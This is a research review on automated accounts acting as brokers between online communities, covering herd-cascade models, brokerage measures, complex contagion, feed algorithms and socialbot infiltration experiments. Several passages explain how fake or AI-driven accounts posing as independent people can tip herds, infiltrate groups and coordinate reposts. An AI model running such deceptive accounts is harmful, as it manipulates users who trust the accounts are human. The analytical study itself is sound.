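# Automated accounts as brokers in social networks, and their effect on information cascades

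## What are information cascades, brokers and automated accounts?

An automated account, or bot, is a social media account on which software does all or most of the posting or interacting. A broker is an account that links groups with few or no other connections between them. News and rumours must cross between groups to spread widely, so researchers have asked whether bots can gain outsized influence by acting as brokers, and whether generative AI makes this easier. This research draws on the economics of copying, the sociology of who knows whom, and a newer literature on bots. These fields do not always use terms in the same way, and "cascade" causes the most confusion.

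### Two meanings of "cascade"

In research on social media, a cascade is usually a record of sharing. *Identifying Influential Brokers on Social Media from Social Network Structure* (Tsugawa and Watabe, 2022) defines it as an original post plus the sequence of reshares that follows. This is a diffusion cascade, and "cascade" has this meaning below unless stated otherwise.

Economists use the word "cascade" for a herd cascade, in which a run of people copy earlier choices and set aside their own information. Herding and sharing can each happen without the other. For example, a million people might share a video because each of them liked it, and a herd can form outside a restaurant without anyone sharing anything.

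*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) uses the example of a hundred people choosing in turn between restaurants A and B. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51 percent chance that A is better, and each person also has a private tip. All the tips are equally reliable, and ninety-nine of them favour B. The one person whose tip favours A happens to choose first and goes to A. The second person reasons that the first person's tip and her own cancel out, so she relies on the initial 51 percent and also goes to A. Her choice gives the third person no new information, so he reasons the same way, and all hundred people eat at A.

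Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published a similar model the same year in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). The version in their review with Omer Tamuz, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), is the easiest to calculate with. People decide in turn whether to adopt a new product, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal, assumed here to be right 70 percent of the time, and can see what earlier people chose but not their signals.

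Ann chooses first and follows her signal. Bob can work out Ann's signal from her choice. If his own signal matches hers, he makes the same choice. If it differs, the two signals cancel, and the review assumes that he follows his own. Either way, his choice reveals his signal.

Now suppose that Ann and Bob both adopt, and that Carol's signal is bad. She has to compare two explanations for two good signals and one bad one:

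- If the product is good, the chance of those signals is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147.
- If the product is bad, the chance is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063.

The probability that the product is good is therefore 0.147 / (0.147 + 0.063), or 70 percent, so Carol should adopt despite her own bad signal. She would also have adopted with a good signal, so people after her can learn nothing from her choice. Everyone who follows faces the same evidence that she did.

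Everyone in this story chooses sensibly, but the crowd still settles on the wrong choice about 16 percent of the time. In the 1992 version, Bob tosses a coin when the signals cancel, which makes his choice less informative and raises the figure to about 25 percent. If people could see each other's signals as well as their choices, a large enough crowd would almost surely make the right choice.

If two bots replace Ann and Bob and endorse a bad product, and Carol takes them for independent people, she still calculates a 70 percent chance that the product is good and adopts it. Given her bad signal, the correct figure is 30 percent, because only her own signal contains information about the product. Everyone after her also adopts it, so two fabricated endorsements at the start raise the risk of a mistaken herd from 16 percent to 100 percent.

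*Observational Learning with Fake Agents* (Poojary and Berry, 2020) models people choosing in turn whether to endorse a product, when some fraction of accounts are fake and always endorse. Everyone knows the fraction but not which accounts are fake. An endorsement then deserves less weight than a refusal, since only honest people refuse. If each person's private signal is right 70 percent of the time, two endorsements still start a herd as long as fakes make up less than about 31 percent of the queue. Above that it takes three, so adding fakes can backfire. By the paper's formulas, the chance of a herd towards a bad product falls from about 37 percent just below the threshold to about 21 percent just above it. Real users do not know what fraction of the accounts they see is fake, so they could easily be too trusting or too suspicious.

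These herds are also fragile. However many people follow Carol, their choices rest on only two private signals, so one new piece of public evidence as good as a single private signal is enough to make people consult their own signals again. The model also describes a strict setting, in which people choose between two options in a fixed order and see all earlier choices. The 2021 review describes several variations in which people learn better, for instance when they can choose from a continuous range of actions that reflects how confident they are. The model is therefore good evidence that fabricated endorsements *can* tip a crowd of sensible people, but finding out how often they do so on a real platform requires data.

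### Weak ties, structural holes and brokers

In the herd model, each person can see the choices of everyone ahead of them, but people in a social network see mostly the choices of their own contacts, so how a cascade spreads depends partly on who is connected to whom.

*The Strength of Weak Ties* (Granovetter, 1973) argues that if Alice is close to both Bill and Cleo, then Bill and Cleo will probably get to know each other. Granovetter exaggerated this into a rule that they always do, and applied it to bridges, which are ties that provide the only path between two people. Under the rule, Alice's strong tie to Bill cannot be a bridge if she also has a strong tie to Cleo, because she can also reach Bill through Cleo. Bridges are therefore almost always weak ties. A rumour that people pass only to close friends keeps returning to those who have already heard it, while one passed between acquaintances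 spreads beyond the clique.

Granovetter noted that true bridges are rare in large networks, and he extended the argument to "local" bridges, ties whose removal would leave only a long path between the two people they connect. His rumour example involves simple contagion, in which one exposure is enough. Things that people adopt only after hearing about them from several sources (complex contagion) may not spread the same way.

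Burt (2004), in *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, moved the emphasis from the tie to the gap it spans, which he called a structural hole. His example compares two managers with seven contacts each. James's contacts all belong to one cluster and mostly know each other, while Robert's come from three separate groups and do not know each other. Robert therefore hears more varied information, hears it earlier, and can carry an idea from a group where it is familiar to one where it is new. In Burt's data from a large American electronics company, people in positions like Robert's had a disproportionate share of the pay, promotions and well-rated ideas.

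Brokers can stand in different relations to the groups they connect. Gould and Fernandez, in a 1989 paper, separated five roles according to who belongs to which group:

| Role | What the broker does |
|---|---|
| Coordinator | Passes things between members of its own group |
| Gatekeeper | Brings outside material into its own group |
| Representative | Carries its own group's material to outsiders |
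| Itinerant broker, or consultant | Passes things between two members of a group it does not belong to |
| Liaison | Passes things between two different groups and belongs to neither |

A broker in any of these roles may bring the other parties together or keep them apart. Kwon, Rondi and colleagues (2020), in *Network Brokerage*, a review of 170 studies, call the first type the *tertius iungens*, the third who joins, and the second the *tertius separans*, the third who separates. A colleague who introduces two people with a common problem is joining them. A dealer who buys from one person and sells to another, and makes sure they never meet, profits from keeping them apart. The older name for the second type is *tertius gaudens*, the third who benefits, but Kwon and colleagues point out that a broker can also benefit from joining people. Obstfeld, Borgatti and Davis (2014), in *Brokerage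 as a process*, add the conduit, who only passes things on, as a bot does when it reposts everything with a certain hashtag. A bot that reposts only the ugliest messages from each of two political camps, so that each sees the worst of the other, is closer to a *tertius separans*.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to bots. Kwon and colleagues excluded computer simulations, nonhuman networks and anything outside a work or professional setting, so their evidence that brokers do well is about people at work. A manager in Robert's position benefits partly from understanding what both sides are saying and translating between them, which bots could not do for most of their history.

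### Measuring a bridging position

Researchers need numerical measures to find brokers among millions of accounts. Three are common, and they can give conflicting results even on a network of ten accounts.

Six of the ten accounts belong to a gardening community. Hana is linked to each of the other five (Ali, Bea, Carl, Dina and Emil), and Ali and Bea are also linked to each other. Three accounts, Finn, Gwen and Ivo, belong to a cycling community and are all linked to one another. The tenth account, Max, is linked to Ali and Bea and to Finn and Gwen, and is the only connection between the gardeners and the cyclists.

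An account's **betweenness** is the share of shortest paths between other accounts that pass through it. The nine accounts other than Max form 36 pairs. Eighteen of those pairs are a gardener and a cyclist, and every path between the two runs through Max. No shortest path between the other pairs runs through Max, so its betweenness is 18/36, or 50 percent.

Hana's betweenness is higher. Nine pairs of gardeners have no direct link and reach each other through her. Carl, Dina and Emil also depend on her to reach Max (three pairs) and the cyclists (nine more). She therefore connects 21 of the 36 pairs, or 58 percent. Hana has the most links and the highest betweenness in the network, but no links outside gardening.

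The **participation score** picks up the difference. It shows how evenly an account's links are spread over communities:

P = 1 − Σ(k_c/k)²

Here k is the number of links the account has and k_c is the number that go to community c. All five of Hana's links go to gardeners, so her score is 1 − (5/5)² = 0. Max has two links to each community, so his score is 1 − (2/4)² − (2/4)² = 0.5, the maximum for two communities.

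So a hub is not necessarily a broker between groups. Hana is important within her own group, which makes her a coordinator in Gould and Fernandez's scheme, while Max links two groups. But the participation score has a limitation too, because it ignores how many other accounts link the same groups. If a hundred others also had links to both gardeners and cyclists, Max would still score 0.5, although there would no longer be a hole for it to span. It therefore makes sense to look at both numbers.

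The **broker score** is based on resharing behaviour rather than network position. Tsugawa and Watabe define an account's score as the number of users who reshare posts after that account has reshared them, counting each user only once across all posts. Suppose Carl posts a photo, and Hana, Ali, Max, Finn, Gwen and Dina reshare it in that order. Three users reshare it after Max and five after Hana, so Max's broker score is 3 and Hana's is 5.

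But Dina, one of Max's three, is linked only to Hana, so she must have seen the photo there and would have reshared it whether or not Max existed. The broker score is based on who came later, which is weak evidence of influence. Tsugawa and Watabe acknowledge that the effect of a single reshare is hard to measure directly, so they assume that accounts which join many large cascades early are influential.

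In two Twitter datasets, one of Japanese users and one of posts about the 2015 Nepal earthquake, the overlap between the top accounts by broker score and the top accounts by betweenness and other measures of centrality was below 15 percent. The reason is probably a mix of position being a poor guide to influence and the broker score being a noisy measure of it. With so little overlap, a study that finds bots with high betweenness has not necessarily found bots with high broker scores.

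### Bots, fake people and accounts in between

The three measures would be the same whether Max were a person or a program. Academic definitions of a bot differ. Ng and Carley (2025), in *What is a Social Media Bot?*, collected eighteen published from 2016 to 2024. Some require malice, some require that the bot imitate a human, and several include accounts that are only partly automated. Ng and Carley define a bot as an automated account that creates, distributes or collects content, or that forms or dissolves relationships, whatever its purpose. They use the term "bridging bot" for one that forms links between two communities and does nothing with content.

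Leaving purpose out of the definition seems right, since many bots are useful and openly automated. One account in Ng and Carley's data, @CoronaUpdateBot, posted public health information during the pandemic. An openly labelled bot like this may well be a broker, but it does not pose as an independent person, which is what caused the damage in Carol's case.

In a human-run fake account, by contrast, somebody types every post by hand under an invented name. It is not a bot, but two such accounts would fool Carol just as well as two automated ones. In mixed accounts, software does the routine posting and a person steps in when somebody replies, or a person writes the posts and software spreads them. A mixed account counts as automated here if software does most of the work, though this is a matter of degree and outsiders often can't tell. Accounts of any of these kinds may also work together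 while hiding who runs them. This is called coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and it need not involve automation.

An AI-driven account is an automated account whose text or decisions come from a generative model. An older bot might repost whatever contains a keyword, while an AI-driven account can answer a reply or reword a gardener's complaint to appeal to a cyclist. It can do this openly as a bot or while posing as a person.

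Researchers seldom have confirmation from operators of which accounts are automated. Ng and Carley estimated that bots made up about a fifth of some 200 million Twitter users, but they relied on detection software, which mislabels some humans as bots and some bots as humans.

### Position, influence and effect

Max may connect the gardeners and the cyclists without shaping what the cyclists think. Concluding that Max does influence them depends on three separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

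The claim about **position** is that a bot sits between groups that have little other contact. Researchers can settle it with a map of the links between accounts and a reliable way to tell bots from people.

The claim about **influence** is that the bot's position gives it power over what spreads, so that posts travel further, or to different people, than they would without it. Testing this means comparing what happened with what would have happened without Max. Gwen may follow a gardening magazine on another platform and have been about to post Carl's photo anyway. The position does not guarantee influence, even for a person. Burt wrote that "Networks do not act"; they are a context in which people may or may not act.

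The claim about **effect** is that the influence changes what people share or believe. Finn may reshare the photo to make fun of it, and Gwen may reshare it and forget it within the hour. A long diffusion cascade shows that content spread, which can happen without anyone changing their mind.

Writers often cite evidence for one of these claims as if it supported the next. For example, in *Social Features of Online Networks*, Grabowicz, Ramasco and colleagues (2012) sorted Twitter users into groups by who followed whom, and found that links involving users who belonged to several groups were more likely to carry retweets than links inside a group or directly between groups. This is good evidence that information flows through brokers, but weaker evidence that brokerage causes the flow, because people who belong to several groups may also be more active or have more interesting things to pass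 on. Retweet counts also can't show whether anyone's beliefs changed.

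## When does a bridging position help information spread?

How much a broker can pass between two groups depends partly on what is being passed. One person can tell a whole office the football score, but someone deciding whether to join a risky protest will probably want to know that several friends are going. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) call the first kind of spread a simple contagion and the second a complex contagion, which requires at least two sources. They think Granovetter went too far in saying that weak ties help to spread "whatever is to be diffused", because this is true of news and diseases but not of much that people do together.

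### When one source is enough

Suppose a broker has 40 followers in a second group, and nobody else connects that group to the source of a post. Each follower who sees the post reshares it with probability 0.05, so the chance that none of them does is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 0.13. If the broker always passes the post on, the post starts spreading in the second group with probability 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87. If the broker reshares with probability 0.05, like everyone else, that probability falls to 0.05 × 0.87 ≈ 0.04.

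Both brokers have the same position, betweenness and participation score, but the one who always reshares is 20 times as effective. It would take about 46 ordinary brokers, each with 40 followers of their own, to match it. This is the simplest reason to expect bots to matter as brokers, since software can repost everything on a topic at any hour, which few people would do.

How far a post spreads after it reaches the second group depends on how many followers the group's members have. If they also have 40 each, every reshare leads to two more on average, and the post can keep spreading. If they have ten each, there is only one more for every two reshares on average, and the post soon dies out however reliable the broker was.

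The broker could also post the same item repeatedly. If a follower has an independent 0.05 chance of resharing it each time they see it, seeing it ten times raises their chance of resharing to 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. Repetition therefore works in principle under simple contagion, though real followers would presumably get bored or leave.

### When people need a second source

Centola and Macy give several reasons why people might wait for a second source. Some things, such as a strike, are worth joining only if others join too. A strange story is more believable from two people than from one, a haircut or a political cause may seem more acceptable once friends have adopted it, and excitement builds in a crowd.

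In all these cases, spread depends on the number of separate sources rather than the number of exposures. If people in the example consider resharing a post (still with probability 0.05) only after two different accounts have shown it to them, the lone broker cannot spread it, even with ten reposts a day, because all 40 followers have heard from only one account. Adding a second broker who always reshares and has the same 40 followers brings the probability that at least one follower reshares back up to 0.87. That probability is 0.40 if the two brokers have only ten followers in common, and zero if they have none.

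Coordination makes a post much more likely to spread. If two ordinary brokers each reshare one post in twenty, independently, they will both pick the same post only once in 400 times, so the post starts spreading with probability 0.002. Two accounts under common control can always pick the same post, which makes it 400 times more likely to start spreading and favors anyone who can run several accounts cheaply. As with the fake endorsements that misled Carol, this works only if the followers take the accounts for separate people. After both accounts share the post, at least two of the 40 followers must reshare it before anyone else in the group can hear from two sources, which happens with probability 0.60.

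The earlier example of the gardeners and cyclists shows why the usual measures miss this. Suppose people take something up only after hearing about it from two others, and every gardener has taken it up. Max hears about it from Ali and Bea and takes it up too. But Finn and Gwen, his two contacts among the cyclists, have heard about it only from him, so it stops there. If another broker, Nora, had the same four links, Finn and Gwen would hear from both Max and Nora and take it up. Ivo would then hear from Finn and Gwen, so all the cyclists would take it up.

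Nora's arrival allows Max to be useful, but it also cuts Max's betweenness from 50 percent to 20 percent, because half of the shortest paths between the communities now run through her. Betweenness is highest for accounts that no other account can replace, but a complex contagion needs several accounts connecting the same communities. A search for bots with high betweenness could therefore miss a team of bots that together form an effective bridge.

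Centola and Macy worked out how wide a bridge has to be in a model where people are arranged in a ring and each knows the two nearest people on each side. If people adopt a behaviour after contact with one source, a single tie across the ring is enough to make a shortcut. If they need two sources, it takes three ties: two to convert someone on the far side and a third to help that person convert a neighbour. If they need three sources, it takes six. Ties placed at random almost never land in the right arrangement, even in a ring of 16 people. In the model, moving ties to make shortcuts also tends to break the local chain along which the behaviour was spreading.

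Tschofenig and Guilbeault (2025) found in *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* that even a bridge of the right width may work in only one direction. Suppose Max and Nora are gone and three links join the communities directly: Ali to Finn, Bea to Finn and Bea to Gwen. If the gardeners adopt something first, Finn hears from Ali and Bea, and Gwen then hears from Bea and Finn. It can also spread from the cyclists to the gardeners, since Bea hears from Finn and Gwen, and Ali then hears from Finn and Bea. If Gwen knows Carl instead of Bea, the gardeners can still convert the cyclists, but the cyclists can't convert the gardeners, because no gardener knows more than one cyclist.

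In simulations on artificial and real networks, Tschofenig and Guilbeault found that bridges rarely work equally well in both directions. Complex contagions also tended to flow from the poorly connected edge of a network towards its well-connected core, the opposite of what standard centrality measures suggest. These are results about models, but they held up under other rules for how people adopt things.

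However, the rule that people never act on a single source is probably too strict. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) shows that letting people occasionally adopt a behaviour after hearing from one contact is enough to reverse Centola and Macy's result. The behaviour spreads along local ties, helped by these early adopters, until it fills a long stretch of the ring. By then so many long ties lead out of the stretch that two of them are likely to reach the same distant person. With a threshold of two sources, the necessary rate of early adoption falls as one over the square root of the population, so for a million people it is on the order of one in a thousand. The result requires people to keep the behaviour for at least a while after adopting it.

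Eckles and colleagues also cite field studies in which a second adopting contact raised the rate of adoption by less than a factor of five. In the example, if two sources give each follower a 0.05 chance of resharing, then one source gives more than a 0.01 chance. If a lone broker always reshares, the probability that at least one of its 40 followers does too is at least 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33. A single bridge is therefore much weaker for complex contagions than for simple ones, but it probably still helps.

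### Why the best brokers belong to both groups

These models treat all links as carrying the same number of messages. In practice, people tend to hear less from contacts outside their own circle. Aral and Van Alstyne (2011), in *The Diversity-Bandwidth Trade-off*, studied this in the e-mail of an executive recruiting firm. Suppose a recruiter gets 100 messages a month from a close colleague and five from a distant contact, and that ten of the colleague's messages and four of the distant contact's contain something new. Each message from the distant contact is far more likely to contain news, but the colleague still delivers more of it. They argue that bridging a structural hole is less worthwhile when contacts know their subjects in depth or when their knowledge changes quickly, and news on social media changes quickly.

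If the trade-off arises because people have little time for distant contacts, a bot could avoid the limit on the sender's side, since software can post to two communities as often as to one. But the people in those communities still have limited attention and may ignore an account that means nothing to them.

Some evidence comes from the Twitter study by Grabowicz and colleagues, who treated mentions, in which one user addresses another by name, as a sign of a personal relationship. Mentions were most common inside groups and between similar groups. Retweets between groups were most likely when the groups were neither very similar nor very different, as one would expect if people want both novelty and regular contact.

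Links to users who belonged to several groups carried mentions about as often as links inside a group did, and they were more likely to carry retweets the more outside groups those users belonged to. The successful brokers in this data were therefore members of both communities rather than outsiders connecting them. A bot that only follows accounts in two communities is less a part of them, even if it looks the same on a map of who follows whom.

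### Finding influential brokers in real data

Tsugawa and Watabe found an overlap of less than 15 percent between central accounts and influential brokers on Twitter, which is close to what chance would produce. They compared the top tenth of accounts on each measure, and two unrelated lists would overlap by about 10 percent. The overlap was between 10 and 15 percent in their Japanese data, which covers some 350,000 users and 30 million retweets from January 2014. It was below 10 percent in the data on the Nepal earthquake, which covers about 270,000 users, so picking accounts by their centrality there was no better than picking them at random. The overlap reached about 20 percent only on Digg, a site where voting for a story showed it to the voter's followers.

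Centrality better identified the users who could spread their own posts. The list of these users overlapped with the list of good brokers by only 18 percent in the Japanese data and by less than 1 percent in the Nepal data.

An account's position in the network still helps somewhat in identifying brokers. Tsugawa and Watabe trained a machine-learning model on a fifth of the accounts, using features of each account's wider neighbourhood, such as how central the followers of its followers are. They then used it to find the top tenth of brokers among the rest. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged accounts that are top brokers with the share of top brokers that are flagged, and is 1 for a perfect result. The model scored between 0.35 and 0.68. But when they trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, it scored between 0.05 and 0.17, less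 than the roughly 0.18 that flagging every account would score. The features that make a position good for brokerage seem to differ between networks.

It is also unclear whether these brokers caused posts to spread. Tsugawa and Watabe note that they may just have been early to share posts that were going to be popular anyway. A bot that reposts whatever is starting to trend would get an excellent broker score without influencing anybody. The usual data can't show whether brokers had an effect, because they don't record which reshare led to which. *Beyond Direct Retweets* (2026), a study of Italian Twitter during the pandemic, had to work around the same gap.

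### People who post in two languages

*Bridging Nations* (Mendelsohn, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to measuring the influence of human brokers. The researchers studied 7.7 million Twitter users in 30 European countries and counted people as multilingual if at least a tenth of their original posts were in each of two languages. Some multilingual users differ from other users in ways unrelated to language, such as how often they post, so the researchers compared multilingual users with monolingual users who had similar follower counts, activity levels and account ages.

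Posting in two languages raised a user's betweenness by 13.5 percent. To test for influence, the researchers checked whether having a multilingual contact changed what monolingual users shared. Those with at least one such contact had about 16 times the odds of sharing a link to a website typical of the other language, and four times the odds of sharing one of that language's hashtags. The website figure makes the effect look larger than it is, because people share foreign websites so rarely that even a small increase multiplies the odds.

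On average, the effect was larger between countries that are far apart, and for hashtags about politics, health campaigns and jobs. This fits Burt's idea that brokers matter most where information has few other routes. A Swede can pick up Norwegian news in many ways, while Russian news may reach a Spaniard mainly through a few acquaintances who post in Russian. But the effect was clearly positive in only about half of the testable cases, and most of the others showed no clear effect in either direction.

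The comparison also did not account for people's interests. A German user with a Turkish-speaking contact may have family in Turkey and might well share Turkish links anyway, so the results probably overstate how much the contact matters. They are still better evidence of influence than a broker score, because they compare people who have a broker among their contacts with similar people who don't.

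Some human brokers connect whole platforms. *Bridging the Narrative Divide* (2025) identified 2,864 "bridge users" among people who posted on X or on Truth Social, a smaller platform. They were 0.33 percent of all users and wrote about 2 percent of the posts, but played a disproportionately large role in spreading stories from one platform to the other. But the study selected them because they belonged to communities that spanned both platforms, so the selection method partly explains this result.

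### What recommendation feeds change

Grabowicz and colleagues discarded retweets between people with no follow link, which made sense when users mostly saw posts from accounts they followed. Modern feeds also include posts that an algorithm picks from elsewhere on the platform. If Finn's feed includes Ali's gardening posts, they can reach him without Max. In the worked example, a post that a feed shows to 40 people in the second group has a 0.87 chance of starting to spread there, the same as with the perfectly reliable broker. A feed can also keep a broker's post from some of the broker's followers. If only half of them see it, the probability falls from 0.87 to 0.64.

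Posts spread outside the follow network even before algorithms chose much of what people saw. Tamura, Tsugawa and Watabe (2025), in *Revisiting Information Diffusion Beyond Explicit Social Ties*, examined four Twitter datasets, mostly from before the site began to rank its timeline in 2016. They looked for reposts by users who followed neither the author nor anyone who had already reposted. Among users three or more steps from the author, more than half of all reposts were of this kind. These reposts crossed from one community to another more often than ordinary reposts did, though they tended to lead to fewer further reposts. Tamura and colleagues could not tell whether people had found the posts through search, trending topics, other websites or recommendations. But it seems that posts could cross many apparent gaps in the follow network by other routes, so an account that looked like the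 only bridge between two communities might not have been.

Algorithms have since come to select much of the feed. Wang and Chang (2026), in *Modest Algorithmic Mediation can Maximize Topical Diversity in Hybrid Human-AI Systems*, put the share of posts that Twitter's algorithm selected at zero before 2016 and about half by 2018. This estimate is rough because they did not have Twitter's records and inferred it by fitting a model to the range of topics in retweets by some 18,000 users. Those users also retweeted more than three times as much in 2018 as in 2014, which makes the algorithm's effect harder to isolate.

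In Wang and Chang's model, a modest amount of recommendation broadens the range of topics people share, while a large amount narrows it, because the algorithm keeps supplying more of what each person has shared before. Such an algorithm would rarely show gardening posts to a cyclist who had never shared one, so Max would still have a role in introducing Finn to gardening. After that, the algorithm could supply him with more posts on the subject.

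Platforms also recommend people to follow, which affects brokers differently from recommending posts. The simulation study *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) models the two kinds of recommendation separately. Suggesting that Finn follow Ali adds a lasting link between the communities, so Max is less necessary from then on. Showing Finn one of Ali's posts gets that post across but doesn't change the network.

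A feed's ranking rule affects how much an account's network position helps its posts get seen. Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility*, simulated 1,000 users for 30 days under six ranking rules. When the feed ranked all posts on the platform by popularity, fewer than 2 percent of posts appeared in anyone's feed, and having many links did little to help an account's posts appear. A post's popularity within the first two hours almost perfectly predicted how often the feed would show it later, although the simulated users were reacting at random. With such a feed, the operator of an automated account would gain more from arranging early likes than from looking for a structural hole.

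But the best-connected accounts gained reach when the feed reserved up to 60 percent of its places for accounts that the user followed and ranked those posts by popularity. They reached a share of users up to 40 percentage points higher than when the same feed ranked posts by date. Hana, with five links to other gardeners, would therefore gain more from this rule than Max, with four links across two communities. However, Morini and colleagues did not test bridging accounts specifically. None of these studies followed the same brokers before and after a platform introduced ranking, which would be the most direct way to find out what the brokers lost.

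Bluesky lets outside developers run their own feeds. In *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, Wang and Singhal (2026) studied how these feeds rank the same text when different people post it. They took repeated snapshots of the top 50 posts in 1,366 feeds and matched identical posts of about the same age. In a third of the matched sets, one copy made the top 50 and another did not. Accounts whose posts the feed had shown before did better. Accounts new to a feed lost 74 percent of head-to-head comparisons even when they had more followers than their rival. This suggests that a newly created bot would start at a disadvantage in such feeds, however well placed it was in the follower network.

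Social links still matter. *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026) examined local news posts on the Russian network VKontakte and found that likes from people two steps away helped to predict whether a user would like a post. This could be because feeds show people what their friends' friends are doing, or because popular posts are more visible to everyone. The study also describes how a feed can hide sources. If friends in three separate circles have all liked a post but the user takes in only four items, those items may come from just two of the circles. This could stop a complex contagion even where the network has enough brokers to carry it, because followers who need two sources may see only one.

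## How do bots come between groups of users, and with what effect?

To carry something from the gardeners to the cyclists, an account has to notice it, put it in a form that suits the cyclists, and get it to them. People do this by reading and talking, and Salge, Karahanna and Thatcher (2022), in *Algorithmic Processes of Social Alertness and Social Transmission*, used case studies of Twitter bots to work out how software does it. They call the process algorithmic conduit brokerage, although the bots they describe also rework what they pass on, which a pure conduit would not do.

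### How a bot passes things on

The process starts with an action trigger, a rule about what the bot should look for. The bot retrieves and rearranges whatever fits the rule, a stage Salge and colleagues call algorithmic social alertness. In the next stage, algorithmic social transmission, the bot adds to the material and distributes it, either by making it easier for strangers to find or by aiming it at particular people.

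Some bots have very simple triggers. *Understanding Bots in Social Movements* (Salge, 2018) describes a teaching bot called 101-a-tron, which sends someone a link about human rights when an authorised user asks it to.

Suppose the council plans to close a path that runs past the gardeners' allotments, and Ali complains about it to the other gardeners. A bot triggered by the path's name finds his post and attaches a link to the council's notice. It also adds a hashtag that cyclists use, which makes the post easier to discover, and mentions Finn by name, which sends him a notification. Finn does not have to follow the bot for either to work, so a map of who follows whom might not show the bot as a broker.

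Salge had already found both techniques among bots in Brazil's 2013 protests. Mentions let a bot reach many people who had no contact with each other, using few messages. Hashtags from inside and outside the movement let it connect the protest to other subjects. She concluded that the bots acted as broadcasters and brokers at once.

Salge and colleagues think bots differ from human brokers in consistency, speed and scale. A person who hears about the path may be too busy to mention it, or may decide that the cyclists won't care, whereas a bot's trigger fires every time. The bot can therefore resemble the broker in the earlier example who always reshares and is 20 times as effective as an ordinary one. Bots can also respond faster than people and handle far more posts.

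But the bot is this consistent because it doesn't process what the posts mean. It would treat a joke about the path, or a post from a gardener who wants it closed, the same way as Ali's complaint. A human broker like Burt's Robert could tell them apart. The theory also describes only what bots do, not the effects. Case studies are good evidence that some bots work like this, but they can't show how common such bots are or whether people act on what they receive.

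### Getting a foothold among human users

People can easily ignore a stranger who mentions them, so a bot usually does better if they follow it or accept it as a friend. Researchers call gaining these connections infiltration, and early experiments found that it was not difficult.

*The Socialbot Network* (Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues, 2011) tested how readily Facebook users would befriend 102 fake profiles. Over eight weeks the profiles sent 8,570 friend requests, and people accepted 3,055 of them (36 percent). The bots first approached 5,053 users picked at random, of whom 19.3 percent accepted. They then approached 3,517 friends of those who had accepted, and more than half of these accepted too. The paper gives the number as 1,921 (54.6 percent), while The Register (2011) reported 2,079 (59 percent). The second figure is probably right, because adding it to the acceptances from the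 random users gives the total of 3,055. The acceptance rate reached about 80 percent among users who had many friends in common with a bot.

Mutual friends may not explain the whole difference. Boshmaf and colleagues found that people with more friends were more likely to accept a request from a stranger. A user's friends tend to have more friends than the average user, because popular people appear on more friend lists, so the second group may have been more willing to accept strangers from the start.

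These results suggest that a bot can get deeper into a group more easily than it can enter a new one. A bot with a dozen friends in a gardening group is still a stranger to members of a cycling group. But entering a new group is still fairly easy. If each stranger has an independent 19.3 percent chance of accepting a friend request, a bot that asks ten people in each of two groups has a 78 percent chance of making at least one friend in each. The experiment is 15 years old, though, and people may have become warier.

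Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) ran 96 bots on Sina Microblog, the Chinese platform now better known as Weibo, and the bots gained 5,546 followers in 42 days, or about 58 each (*Exploring the construction and infiltration strategies of social bots in sina microblog*). However, following an account takes little effort, and a follower may never read its posts.

Bots with similar numbers of followers can attract very different numbers of mentions, as a contest in February 2011 showed. *Socialbots* (Hwang, Pearce and Nanis, 2012) includes an account of it by two members of the winning team. Three teams released bots among the same 500 Twitter users for two weeks and scored points for follows and mentions. The winning bot gained 107 followers from the group and 198 mentions. Of the other two, one gained 99 followers and 28 mentions, and the other gained 119 followers but only 17 mentions.

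Being mentioned is not the same as having influence either. A rival team set up an account to warn people that the winner was behaving like a bot. The warnings prompted users to ask the winner whether it was a bot, and it gained more points from their questions than it lost when people unfollowed it.

### Bots that introduce people to each other

Hwang, Pearce and Nanis then tested whether bots could create ties between people as well as collect followers. The company they had founded, the Pacific Social Architecting Corporation, tracked 2,700 Twitter users in nine randomly assigned groups of 300. According to CIOL, a technology news site that carried *MIT Technology Review*'s account, the company watched the groups for 33 days without bots and then 21 days with one bot in each group. The bots retweeted messages and introduced users to each other by replying to one and mentioning another.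 Each bot attracted an average of 62 new followers.

The best-known result is a 43 percent increase, but news reports differ on what increased. The Daily Dot wrote that being retweeted by a bot could increase a user's follower count by 43 percent, which would be a surprisingly large effect for a retweet. CIOL described it as an increase in follows within the groups, compared with the period before the bots.

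The article by Hwang and colleagues does not give the 43 percent figure, but it supports CIOL's version, because it says that the bots raised the rate at which human users befriended each other, in one case to more than three times normal. The Daily Dot reports a 355 percent increase for one group, which would be more than four times normal, so it may have meant 355 percent *of* the normal rate.

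Mitter, Wagner and Strohmaier (2013), in *Understanding The Impact Of Socialbot Attacks In Online Social Networks*, reanalysed the company's data and counted 5.49 new links a day among the targeted users before the bots arrived and 7.62 a day afterwards. This was a 39 percent increase, but it amounted to only about 45 extra links among 2,700 people in three weeks.

Mitter and colleagues also checked what had happened before each link formed. They set aside pairs who had already interacted directly, and sorted the remaining links by whether a bot or another person could have brought the two users together:

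| Possible go-between | New links a day before the bots | New links a day with the bots |
|---|---|---|
| Another person only | 1.49 | 1.81 |
| A bot only | 0 | 0.33 |
| Both a bot and a person | 0 | 0.29 |
| Nobody visible in the data | 1.88 | 2.48 |
| All links | 3.36 | 4.91 |

Even if the bots caused every link in the two rows that involve them, they would account for 0.62 of the 1.55 extra links a day, or 40 percent of the rise. The other 60 percent came from links that did not involve a bot. Mitter and colleagues found no evidence that the bots caused the overall increase, though the bots may have made the groups more active in ways that this method misses. When the researchers included a later period in which the bots were still running, the proportion of links with a possible bot go-between rose from 13 to 23 percent, so the bots might have had a larger effect with more time.

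The experiment could not have settled the question, because every group received its bot at the same time. Without a comparison group, any other change on Twitter that month would look like an effect of the bots. Giving bots to only five of the nine groups would have been much more informative.

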